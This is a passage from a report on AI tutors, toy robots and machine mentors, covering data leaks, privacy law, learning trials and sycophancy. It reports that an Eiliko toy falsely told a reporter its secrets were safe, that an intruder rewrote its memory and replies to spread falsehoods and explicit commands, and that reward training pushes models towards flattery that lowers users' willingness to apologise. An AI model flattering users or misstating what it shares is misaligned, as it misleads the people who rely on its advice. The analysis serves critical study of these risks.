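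Apitor's use of outside code was ordinary. In *Does Facial Recognition Technology Make Schools Safer?* (Prothero, 2023), Irene Knapp of Internet Safety Labs, a non-profit that tests products, explained that developers routinely build programs from several companies' code. Knapp said that contracts may forbid misuse of the data, but the companies have no way of knowing what the others do with it.

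In the Altus pilot, pupils' words have to leave the robot to reach ChatGPT. The memory wipe that Rambo described would not delete any copy a supplier held. A parent would need to know which companies receive the conversation, how long each keeps it, and whether any can use it to train AI models.

### People who never agreed

The sensors on a robot or a pair of camera glasses also record people who aren't using the device, such as the pupil at the next desk, a friend visiting after school, or someone walking past. Unlike the owner, these bystanders usually can't read the device's privacy policy.

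Asking for permission only partly solves this. If each family has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all the families in a class of 30 will agree only about 21 per cent of the time. In most classes, a microphone that covers the whole room would record at least one child whose parents had refused. The school would have to exclude that child from the lesson, move the robot to another room or use a microphone with a much shorter range.

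People can also end up in the records because somebody talked about them. The profile of the isolated customer service worker contained a judgement about her family, who may never have spoken to the robot.

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the expectations of the setting in which somebody shared it, even if the information isn't secret. A pupil who tells a tutor about a failed test may expect the class teacher, and perhaps a parent, to find out, but not an advertiser, or a lender ten years later. A single consent form at the start of the school year can't cover all these cases, particularly if the tutor also acts as a wellness coach.

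Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, asked 13 parent-teenager pairs to imagine AI agents in their homes. The families preferred several agents with familiar roles, including a household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist. They wanted clear limits on what each agent could learn from the others, even if one system ran them all. The teenagers also wanted a say in how information about their safety reached their parents.

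Wen and colleagues propose giving each agent a separate memory and having it ask for consent, during the conversation, before it shares anything with another agent. The study was small and the agents were imaginary, so it can't show whether families would put up with frequent requests. But the proposal suits a robot with several personas, because giving a tutor and a wellness coach different names does little for privacy if both draw on the same memory.

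### Leaks and hijacked robots

In January 2026, two researchers found that anyone with a Google account could open an internal web portal of bondu, a company that makes an AI toy for children aged three to nine. The portal held more than 50,000 transcripts, covering nearly every conversation children had with the toy, as well as the children's names, birth dates and family members' names. Hassan (2026), a US senator, described the incident in a letter to the company, which had acted quickly to fix the fault. One of the researchers noted that everyone at bondu had access because they all shared customer support work.

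Hassan asked how many bondu employees could read the children's data, whether the company checked conversations for signs of abuse, and whether it made sure that data was not evidence of a crime before a parent deleted it. Better security would not remove the conflict between privacy and protection, because a person or a program has to examine what a child says to notice that the child is in danger. A school that promises both will have to decide who reads which conversations, and tell pupils this before they confide in the machine.

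A second case came to light the following month. Staff of two US senators tested a Miko 3 toy robot by capturing its communications with the maker's servers. In a letter to the company, Senator Blackburn's office reported that anyone could download thousands, and possibly tens of thousands, of the toy's audio replies. The recordings did not include the children's own voices, but the replies often contained names and details of conversations, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, published by Senator Blumenthal's office. Miko took the recordings down after receiving the letter.

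The Eiliko leak, reported in October 2026, was much larger. Cybernews reported about 8.3 million exposed conversations, while TechSpot, relaying an investigation by The Verge, reported 13 million. The higher figure is about 190 conversations for each of the 68,000 active robots. Both outlets reported more than 31,000 children's profiles. Azdoufal could search the database by keyword, and a search for "suicide" returned passages in which users asked about death.

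A reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. When the reporter asked whether the toy shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are ..." This was false, since Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. A child would have had no way to check the toy's answer.

Azdoufal also remotely altered the robot's memory and its language model's responses, and it began to insist that the Earth was flat. When the reporter mentioned a teacher, the robot said the teacher was wrong. It later delivered sexually explicit commands. According to Cybernews, an attacker could replace the voice, the model and the instructions without the owner noticing. For a machine in a professional role, such tampering is at least as serious as the leak. An intruder could use the robot to teach a class false history, or to recommend a fraudulent investment in a voice the client had trusted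 for months.

Energize Lab eventually apologised. TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike* reports that the company closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing replies and suspended the robots' long-term memory.

Larger robots have had similar faults. In September 2025, security researchers reported that a person nearby could take full control of several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids, through a weakness in their wireless set-up. Someone who hijacked a humanoid could control its movements as well as its speech. The security firm Alias Robotics separately found that one Unitree humanoid regularly sent data to outside servers without notifying its user.

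Most of these accounts show what data outsiders could reach, but not that criminals used it. The toys were also cheap consumer products, and a school or bank might choose its suppliers more carefully. But an expensive robot that relies on a cloud model still sends its conversations through other companies' systems, and its price is a poor guide to how well those companies protect them.

### Why a more helpful tutor can be a greater risk

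A tutor that receives only typed answers can tell that a pupil got a fraction wrong. A microphone would also let it detect hesitation, and a camera would let it follow the pupil's working on paper and find the step where the mistake occurred. If it stores several months of lessons, it can detect that the pupil makes the same mistake whenever the denominators differ. These additions could improve the teaching, but they also increase the amount of data that an intruder could steal or a company could misuse.

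The losses are also hard to reverse. As Knapp told Prothero, people can't change their face the way they can change a password. A leaked record of a childhood illness or a parent's debts stays true for years.

The number of copies of the data matters as well as their content. Suppose a company that holds a pupil's records has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak each year. Over 13 years of schooling, the chance of at least one leak is about 12 per cent. If five companies each hold a copy and their risks are independent, it rises to about 48 per cent. The real rates are unknown, but each extra copy adds risk, so a school should count a supplier's subcontractors before it adds a camera.

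Fung and colleagues accept that embodied agents may have to store sensitive data to work well, but add that an agent may fail to identify which data is sensitive. In research they cite, software agents carrying out tasks on websites sometimes disclosed private information that the task did not require. An embodied tutor could disclose more, because its sensors collect more information.

It makes sense to judge each sensor separately by what it adds to the service. A camera pointed at a worksheet is obviously useful in a mathematics lesson. A camera that estimates frustration is harder to justify, because its accuracy is disputed and the tutor can ask whether the pupil wants another example. A financial consultant needs to know a client's income, debts and plans, but the client can state these or supply documents. Seeing the client's living room would add little to the advice, though it might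 help a salesperson decide how much to ask for.

### What the law forbids

The robot Miroki's reading of pupils' faces during a lesson in Mishima, reported by News On Japan, would have raised a legal question in the European Union. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. As reasons for the ban, the Act cites the limited reliability of such systems and the way emotional expression varies between cultures, situations and individuals.

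The Act distinguishes between detecting an obvious expression and inferring an emotion from it. The ban would not apply if Miroki only registered a smile, but it probably would if Miroki inferred that the pupil was happy and changed its reply. A head teacher watching the lesson could not tell which the software was doing. Honor's plan to switch off expression recognition around children would avoid the problem.

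The exceptions are narrow. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, medical reasons do not include monitoring general wellbeing, so a school could not use this exception to let a wellness coach read pupils' stress from their faces. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which is data about the body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. A profile built from the content of conversations, like those of Eiliko's users, would probably fall outside the ban. So would a tutor that a family buys for use at home, or a bank's avatar that reads impatience in a customer's voice. The Act generally treats such emotion-reading systems as high-risk and requires their operators to inform the people exposed to them.

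New York State has banned facial recognition in schools. In 2020, four families from Lockport, in the west of the state, sued the education department over their school district's facial recognition system. The district wanted to identify adults on school grounds who might be a threat, and said it would not put pupils in the database. State lawmakers suspended the technology while officials studied it. The study found that the risks outweighed the benefits, partly because most school shooters had been current pupils, whom the system would flag only if staff had already added them to the database. The education commissioner made the ban permanent in September 2023. It also applies to charter schools and some private schools.

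The experts Prothero interviewed disagreed more about a permanent ban than about the risks. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center broadly supported a permanent ban, and warned that schools might start using such systems for other purposes, such as fining parents who collect their children late. But she also pointed out that fingerprint payment had sped up lunch queues and spared children the stigma of saying they received free meals. New York's ban does not cover fingerprints, and DeCandia told WAMC that the state might reconsider facial recognition if it became more accurate.

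The New York and EU rules have almost opposite effects on robot tutors. New York bans a robot in a school from identifying a pupil by face, but the ban does not clearly stop it from estimating an unnamed pupil's mood. The EU forbids schools to infer pupils' moods and covers identification under other rules. In Salamanca, New York, where a planned school robot has caused a dispute over data, any robot would have to recognise pupils by something other than their faces, such as a login.

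The main federal protection for American children online is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, which Apitor broke. The FTC amended it in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now counts voiceprints, facial templates and walking patterns as personal information. A company needs a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC does not regard training AI as integral. Companies must have a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. They may record a child's voice without a parent's consent to answer a request, but must delete the recording immediately.

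These changes address much of what went wrong with the toys. However, the rule protects only children under 13, so two pupils in the same class may have different rights. The FTC has also long allowed schools to consent in place of parents when the data serves only an educational purpose, and the amendments did not settle how far that permission extends. Bystanders are still poorly protected. Hassan asked bondu what protection it gave to children who talked to somebody else's toy. Those children's parents may not know that the toy exists.

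### Technical protections and their gaps

Processing data on the robot does more than any other measure to reduce the number of companies that receive it. If speech recognition and the language model run inside the robot, no cloud supplier needs to receive the conversation. Anyone who takes control of the robot can still get the data, and so can people with physical access unless the robot encrypts what it stores, as Fung and colleagues recommend. A user may also want privacy from the robot's owner, such as a parent or an employer. A model small enough to run on a robot will usually be less capable than one in a data centre, so the lessons may be worse.

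Federated learning lets developers improve a shared model without collecting recordings. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central server. Fung and colleagues warn that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original data from these adjustments. Adding carefully measured random noise, a method called differential privacy, makes reconstruction much harder but can make the model less accurate.

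Deleting recordings sooner limits how much a thief can take at once. If a robot records at a steady rate and its maker deletes everything after 30 days instead of two years, a single break-in yields about 4 per cent as much data. But an intruder who stays connected can copy each conversation as it happens. Deleting a recording doesn't delete the profile drawn from it or a subcontractor's copy, so a retention limit has to cover those too. Earlier deletion also leaves a robot tutor with less information to use in adapting to a student.

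A hardware switch cuts the power to a microphone or camera, so an intruder who controls the software can't turn it back on. This would have helped an Eiliko owner between conversations but not during one, since the robot has to hear a question to answer it. Someone also has to remember to use the switch, and in a classroom that is the teacher rather than the child who wants privacy. Bystanders can easily see a camera shutter from across the room, and a muted microphone needs an equally visible sign.

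Outside inspectors can find faults that a company has missed or ignored. Independent researchers discovered the bondu and Eiliko leaks, and Senate staff found the Miko leak. But these inspections came after the toys were in children's homes, and Energize Lab did not initially respond to repeated attempts to contact it. An inspector who examines only the robot will also miss what happens on the servers, and a company can change its model or suppliers after the inspection. A school or bank would need a contract that lets inspectors examine both the robot and its servers, names every company that receives data, and requires a new inspection when any of these changes.

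## Does a machine teacher help pupils learn, and what can it damage?

A school that lets an AI tutor record its pupils needs good evidence that the tutor helps them learn more. High marks on work done with the tutor's help are weak evidence, because the tutor may have supplied part of the answer. To measure learning, researchers have to test pupils without the tutor. If a pupil gets nine out of ten fraction problems right with hints but only five without them, the lower score is the better guide to what the pupil has learned.

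The main trials of tutors built on language models used on-screen tutors. The evidence on embodied tutors comes mostly from older robots.

### Learning after the tutor is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that a chatbot can raise pupils' marks during practice and lower them afterwards. The trial, described in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, a second used a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a guarded version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

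KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, during practice, pupils with the open chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems than the textbook group, and those with the guarded tutor solved 127 per cent more. On a later test without AI, the open-chatbot group scored 17 per cent worse than the textbook group, while the guarded group scored about the same. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the open chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded tutor prevented most of the damage, but pupils learned no more from it than from their books.

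A Harvard trial had a much better result. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) found that physics students learned more with an AI tutor than in a class where they worked on problems together and got feedback before hearing the lecturer's explanation. Miller and Kestin later described the gains as "approaching a standard deviation". An earlier version of the paper, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, describes 194 students in two groups, each taught two lessons in different ways. According to KQED, Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes he used in class.

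A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by it to get an effect size, often written *d*, which lets them compare tests with different scales:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

On a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks, an effect of 0.2 is worth three marks and would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. An effect of 1 is worth 15 marks and would move the same pupil to the 84th. Effects that large are rare in education, and one review of randomised trials in schools found a median effect of 0.10. The Harvard trial covered only two lessons at a very selective university, so its result may not hold for a full course or for younger pupils.

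Even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn when they expect to be tested without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, an effect size of 0.28. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, an effect size of 0.21. The first test had only five questions, so the initial gain was about a third of a question per student.

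Judging from conversation logs, the benefit seems to have depended on how students used the chatbot. Most users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and did better than the control group on both tests. The 9 per cent who had it do the work for them initially wrote better essays, but lost that advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. This group was probably only about seven people, and they chose to use the chatbot this way, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial's main result.

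*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for tutoring. The trial took place on Eedi's mathematics platform with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. After a wrong answer, 91 pupils received a hint written in advance, while the other 74 chatted with a tutor. Each session was randomly assigned to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human supervisor approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

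| Share of pupils' attempts that succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, straight after help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils had to apply what they knew to a new topic. Human tutors' lead over the written hints shrank from about 26 percentage points on the original question to 4.5 on the next topic. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be zero. The trial had no group that used LearnLM without a supervisor. It also moved the same pupils between human and AI tutors, so it can't show the effect of spending months with only one of them.

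The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), followed 7,200 students for whole terms in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors, coaches that ask questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. They randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. On exams without AI, the tools had an effect of 0.32 in the analysis of individual students and 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes.

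That is a large benefit for a full course, though the student-level interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish trial, so they have found both harm and benefit. Part of the gain may have come from the instructors rethinking their courses, which they might not have done without the trial. The trial was also too small to show which of the many tools worked best.

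*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. It found that students gained equally from AI and human tutors, counting differences within 0.25 standard deviations as equal. That margin is almost as large as the benefit in Li's trial, so one kind of tutor could still be noticeably better than the other.

The Turkish pupils and the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's study both used open chatbots, but the pupils learned less and the undergraduates learned more. The difference in tasks may explain this. A student can remember a fact after one good explanation, but learning to solve equations takes practice, which students miss if a chatbot solves the equations for them. The undergraduates also knew that their pay depended on their performance, which gave them a reason to concentrate. No trial has yet tested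 these explanations against each other.

Satisfaction surveys can't replace such tests. Joo and Ko's pupils gave their scripted AI mentor and teammates 3.54 out of 4 for helping them learn, but nobody measured what they had learned. In Li's trial, students' exam marks rose but their satisfaction didn't measurably change.

### What a robot adds

The broadest evidence on robots is *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 146 earlier studies. Each study used a physical robot to teach a mental skill, such as vocabulary or arithmetic, and tested people afterwards. Seventy-eight of the studies, with 4,819 participants, compared the robot with something else.

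| What the researchers compared | Average effect | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Robot against no training | 0.75 | 8 |
| Robot against a screen | 0.20 | 26 |
| Robot alone against a human teacher | −0.06 | 27 |
| Robot assisting a teacher against a human teacher | 0.88 | 18 |

(The counts of 8 and 26 are inferred from the paper's statistical tests.)

The figure of −0.06 means that people taught by a robot alone learned about as much as people taught by a human. The Hindustan Times reported that robots improved learning only when a teacher was present, which overstates the finding.

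The effect of 0.88 for robots that assist a teacher would lift an average pupil to about the 81st percentile. It should be treated with caution because it is almost nine times the median for randomised trials in schools. These pupils had a teacher and a new machine, and sometimes a redesigned lesson, so the robot may not account for the whole effect. Not all the studies assigned people at random, and de Winter and colleagues gave small studies as much weight as large ones. Effects were three times as large outside Europe as within it (0.53 against 0.17), and the gap remained after they adjusted for what each study compared the robot with. They suspect that researchers are more likely to publish successes, or to describe weak results favourably.

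The meta-analysis provides little evidence about current language models. Its search for studies ended in September 2024, and de Winter and colleagues don't report how many of the robots used such a model. Only two of the included studies, a master's thesis and a conference paper with the same lead author, mention generative AI in their titles. The conference paper found no benefit over a screen. In some of the other studies, a hidden person controlled the robot because it could not perceive its users well enough to work alone.

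It is also unclear whether the benefits last once the robot is no longer new. De Winter and colleagues note that motivation from novelty usually fades quickly, but they do not say how many studies continued beyond that point. People who trained for more than 500 minutes improved more on their earlier scores. This result shows only that more teaching leads to more learning, which would also be true of a human teacher or a textbook.

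The effect of 0.20 over a screen is the most useful figure for a school choosing between a robot and tablets. Judging by the spread of the results, the true average probably lies between 0.05 and 0.35. A study would need about 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably, but the average study had about 62 people in total. In three of the four studies where the robot beat the screen by the most, the robot also offered more interactive feedback or more activities, which a tablet could have provided too.

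Making a robot more sociable doesn't necessarily help pupils learn. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which children learned less from a very sociable robot than from a less sociable one, possibly because the sociable behaviour distracted them.

### Confident errors

Pupils rarely notice a fluently worded error in a subject that is new to them, but a teacher may see its effect when several pupils who used the same tutor make the same unusual mistake in a test.

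In the British trial, supervisors found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted, or about one in 720. At that rate, a class of 30 pupils who each received 20 messages in a lesson would see almost one error per lesson unless somebody caught it. The conditions were also favourable, because LearnLM was given the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. A robot that answers open questions about history, like the one in the Altus pilot, has no such material and will probably make more mistakes.

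Human teachers and textbooks make mistakes too, but a model's error can reach every class that uses it before anyone reports it. Once somebody does, the developer can correct it for all of them at once. The best protection so far is to give the tutor material that a teacher has already checked, as Kestin did at Harvard. This works for planned lessons but not for other questions pupils ask.

### Answers that replace effort

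When an AI tutor does the thinking for pupils, their homework marks rise while their marks on supervised tests stay the same or fall. Teachers can look for this gap by setting a short test without AI soon after the homework. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the work that leads to learning. Rismanchian, one of the paper's researchers, called this "cognitive surrender" and worried that it might extend from word problems to writing and science.

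Teachers can fall into the same habit. In a draft study that also awaits peer review, Sungu and colleagues ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a Turkish chain of private schools. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input, and that the results are not good enough.

The usual defence is to make the tutor give hints and wait for the pupil to try. A machine has an advantage here because it can repeat explanations and produce new practice problems as often as a pupil wants. Most instructors in Li's trial made students attempt a problem before they got the answer, and some students said they liked this.

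But the balance between giving answers and asking questions is hard to get right. One of Li's instructors changed the tutor's instructions several times, and it still gave away answers. LearnLM, by contrast, kept asking questions after pupils had understood, and 44 per cent of the supervisors' edits adjusted the pace so that pupils wouldn't lose patience. A frustrated pupil can also leave a guarded tutor and open an ordinary chatbot on a phone.

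### Accent, language and disability

A tutor that works well on average can still work badly for some pupils. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with young children and with people speaking a second language. Suppose a robot mishears one pupil's correct answers 5 per cent of the time and another's 20 per cent. In a quiz of 20 questions that both pupils answer perfectly, the first loses about one mark and the second about four. If the robot adapts to its pupils, it may then give the second pupil easier work. A teacher could detect these errors by comparing the robot's marks with written answers from the same pupils.

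A robot's accent can also make it hard for pupils to understand. De Winter and colleagues describe research by Singh and colleagues in an under-resourced community school, where the robot had a Westernised accent and pupils depended on a human moderator to confirm what it had said.

Disabled pupils are largely missing from this evidence. The meta-analysis left out studies of people with autism, learning disabilities or hearing impairments because they might learn differently and need different tasks. So a school can't use its averages to judge whether a robot would suit those pupils. This matters for a chain like Altus, which serves many disabled children.

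Machines could well make teaching fairer. A machine tutor can switch between speech and text, slow down, and explain a problem in the language a child speaks at home, which few teachers can do for everyone in a class. De Winter and colleagues also report that, in a study of migrant children in primary school by Konijn and colleagues, a robot taught language better than a tablet did. To find out whether its own tutor makes teaching fairer, a school can report results separately for the groups most at risk, provided that the groups are large enough.

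### Less contact with adults

Pupils who can ask a machine may stop asking their teachers. About a quarter of the 25 instructors that Li and colleagues interviewed noticed changes in how students used human support, and one reported fewer emails about course logistics and fewer office-hour visits. Student engagement did not measurably change overall in the trial, but it was measured mostly by attendance, homework and online activity, which would not show whether a student had stopped talking to staff.

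Losing some office-hour visits may do no harm. One student was glad not to go for every tiny question, and instructors valued a tutor that could help in the evening or at the weekend. If the machine handles routine questions, teachers have more time for difficult ones.

A machine may also help pupils who are too embarrassed to ask a person. In one study that de Winter and colleagues cite, a student felt comfortable practising English with a robot because it was "just a toy". Some researchers program robots to make mistakes so that pupils feel less ashamed of their own.

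But the same comfort can hide a problem from the adults who need to know about it. A teacher who answers a trivial question may also notice that the pupil looks exhausted or has asked the same thing three times. Tutors in the British trial often added personal touches to LearnLM's messages, and one missed being able to greet a pupil she had helped before, because the model had no record of earlier sessions. Some of Li's instructors read the AI's chat logs to find out where students were struggling. This gives teachers some of the information they would have picked up in person, but it reduces students' privacy. A school could instead keep regular conversations between each pupil and a teacher, and watch for pupils who use the AI tutor heavily but no longer speak to staff.

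### Which parts of teaching can a machine take on?

The evidence is strongest for practice with feedback and for explanations that a teacher has planned or checked. Robots have also done well at repetitive exercises. De Winter and colleagues cite a study by Iio and colleagues in which a robot taught syntax drills better than human teachers did, which the researchers attributed to its tireless consistency. In a classroom, a robot could lead such a drill or a quiz while the teacher helps pupils who are stuck. A New York school district similarly planned to have a seated humanoid called Sally answer questions as a teaching assistant. The district paused the project after concerns about pupils' privacy, according to the Hindustan Times.

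De Winter and colleagues report that current robots often can't manage a group, answer spontaneous questions or deal with the unexpected, and that a person may have to step in when an exchange breaks down. Newer language models are probably much better at answering spontaneous questions, but they don't give a robot the authority to stop two pupils fighting or the ability to work out who started it. Robots are already fairly common in education, and *Social robots for education* (Ferrer and Aymerich Franch, 2026) traces 206 deployments in real settings. These deployments show that schools are willing to try robots, but not that robots can run lessons alone.

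None of these trials tested how a tutor responds to a distressed pupil. Supervisors found no harmful content in LearnLM's messages, but the conversations were about mathematics and an adult read every draft. That result isn't evidence that an AI wellness coach would be safe, because its hardest conversations will be about subjects outside any lesson plan.

The case for replacing staff is also weak. *StudentBench* comes closest to supporting it, because its AI tutors worked with little human guidance and students gained about as much from them as from human tutors. But those students were preparing for a graduate admissions test, so they had chosen to study and knew what they needed to learn, whereas a teacher of twelve-year-olds has to persuade many of them to start. KQED reports that Kestin, whose AI tutor got better results than a Harvard class, isn't suggesting that AI should replace professors.

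A fair test of replacing teachers would randomly assign whole classes to a robot, the same model on tablets, or a teacher, and follow them for at least a year. Pupils would need to take exams without AI some months after the teaching ended. The study would also need to record how many pupils in difficulty each class's adults had noticed, since exam marks would not show whether adults were noticing fewer of them.

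## Can a machine mentor advise without flattery or dependence?

A pupil who has stopped talking to teachers may still want advice about a friend, a course or a career, and a machine mentor is always available to give it. Suppose a sixteen-year-old wants to drop chemistry after one bad mark, which she blames on an unfair teacher. A good mentor would ask what went wrong in the test instead of agreeing with her to please her, and would remind her that she needs chemistry for the nursing course she said in September she wanted to take. It might also refer her to a careers adviser who knows the entry requirements. If the mentoring works, she will bring the mentor fewer such decisions next year because she can think them through herself.

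This last aim conflicts with the way companies usually measure a product's success, since a pupil who needs the mentor less will also use it less. Ding and colleagues argue that developers should judge an agent by whether the person's abilities, judgement and relationships improve over time, not by engagement or dependence. They would also have companion agents watch for dependency and bring in a human when they detect it.

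### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can develop unintentionally. A newly built language model imitates many kinds of text, so developers train it further to give answers that people like. In one common method, the model writes two answers to a question and a person picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

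This process can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Reward models usually link the scores *a* and *b* of two answers to the chance that people prefer the first:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

If people choose the flattering answer 55 per cent of the time, it scores about 0.2 higher. In the standard theory, training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2 ÷ β), where β controls how close the model stays to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a model that flattered in half its answers will flatter in 88 per cent of them. Real training rarely reaches this theoretical result, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

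Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A robot mentor could develop the same fault if its maker chose between versions by pupils' ratings or by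 how long pupils kept talking to it.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models, on average, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than humans did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models took their side in 51 per cent of cases. The models also often endorsed plainly harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

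The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds of chat with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received critical advice.

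Participants still trusted the flattering model more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13 per cent higher. Many called it objective or fair, although it had only repeated their own view. A company that relied on their ratings would therefore conclude that the flattering model was the better product, even though it gave worse advice.

The experiment does not show how much of the difference came from flattery. It had no neutral adviser, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore have come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers also did not check whether participants later made peace with the other person.

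A plainer manner probably won't stop flattery from affecting people's judgement. In one of the other experiments, people read either a warm, human-like reply or a neutral, machine-like one, and the tone did not significantly change the effect of flattery. It also didn't matter whether people believed the reply came from a human or an AI. The replies were written, so a robot's face or voice could still have an effect of its own.

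The content of the advice may be easier to fix. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. A developer could instruct a robot mentor to ask how the other person might describe a quarrel before giving an opinion. A school could check the result by describing the same quarrel to the robot twice, once from each side. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier benchmark also led by Cheng, language models told both sides they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of such cases.

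Repeated flattery may also change how people feel about their friends and family. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people who used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contacts. People who used a neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic one. Given a choice of sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent of participants took the sycophantic one. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so there is some demand for a mentor that disagrees.

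### People follow the advice, but does it help them?

The best evidence on whether people act on a machine's personal advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The 2,302 participants were representative of the UK population. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

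Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the model's advice. The model also gave advice to the control group, who discussed hobbies, and 59.5 per cent of them said they had followed it. People were only somewhat more cautious about serious matters. Among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent still followed the advice, as did more than 60 per cent of those given high-stakes advice. Younger people were more likely to follow the advice than older people.

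The advice did not improve people's well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but this difference was gone by the follow-up. In every group, roughly 6 to 8 per cent of people had developed significantly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. Participants also reported their own behaviour, so some may have claimed to follow advice they had forgotten.

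GPT-4o rarely gave harmful advice in these conversations. A separate filter checked each message, and the researchers later judged 0.09 per cent of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. Telling the model to be careful did not measurably reduce the rate, so a robot mentor needs a separate check on its answers as well as good instructions. The trial did not cover people in crisis or months of conversations with the same mentor.

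Well-written advice can have little effect on a person's life. In two studies with 210 participants, *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had experts compare language models' answers to questions about well-being with the most popular answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the models higher overall and for warmth and effectiveness. GPT-4o beat its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy. But the experts were judging single answers. Luettgau and colleagues followed people who received such advice and found no lasting benefit.

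### Does memory or a voice create attachment?

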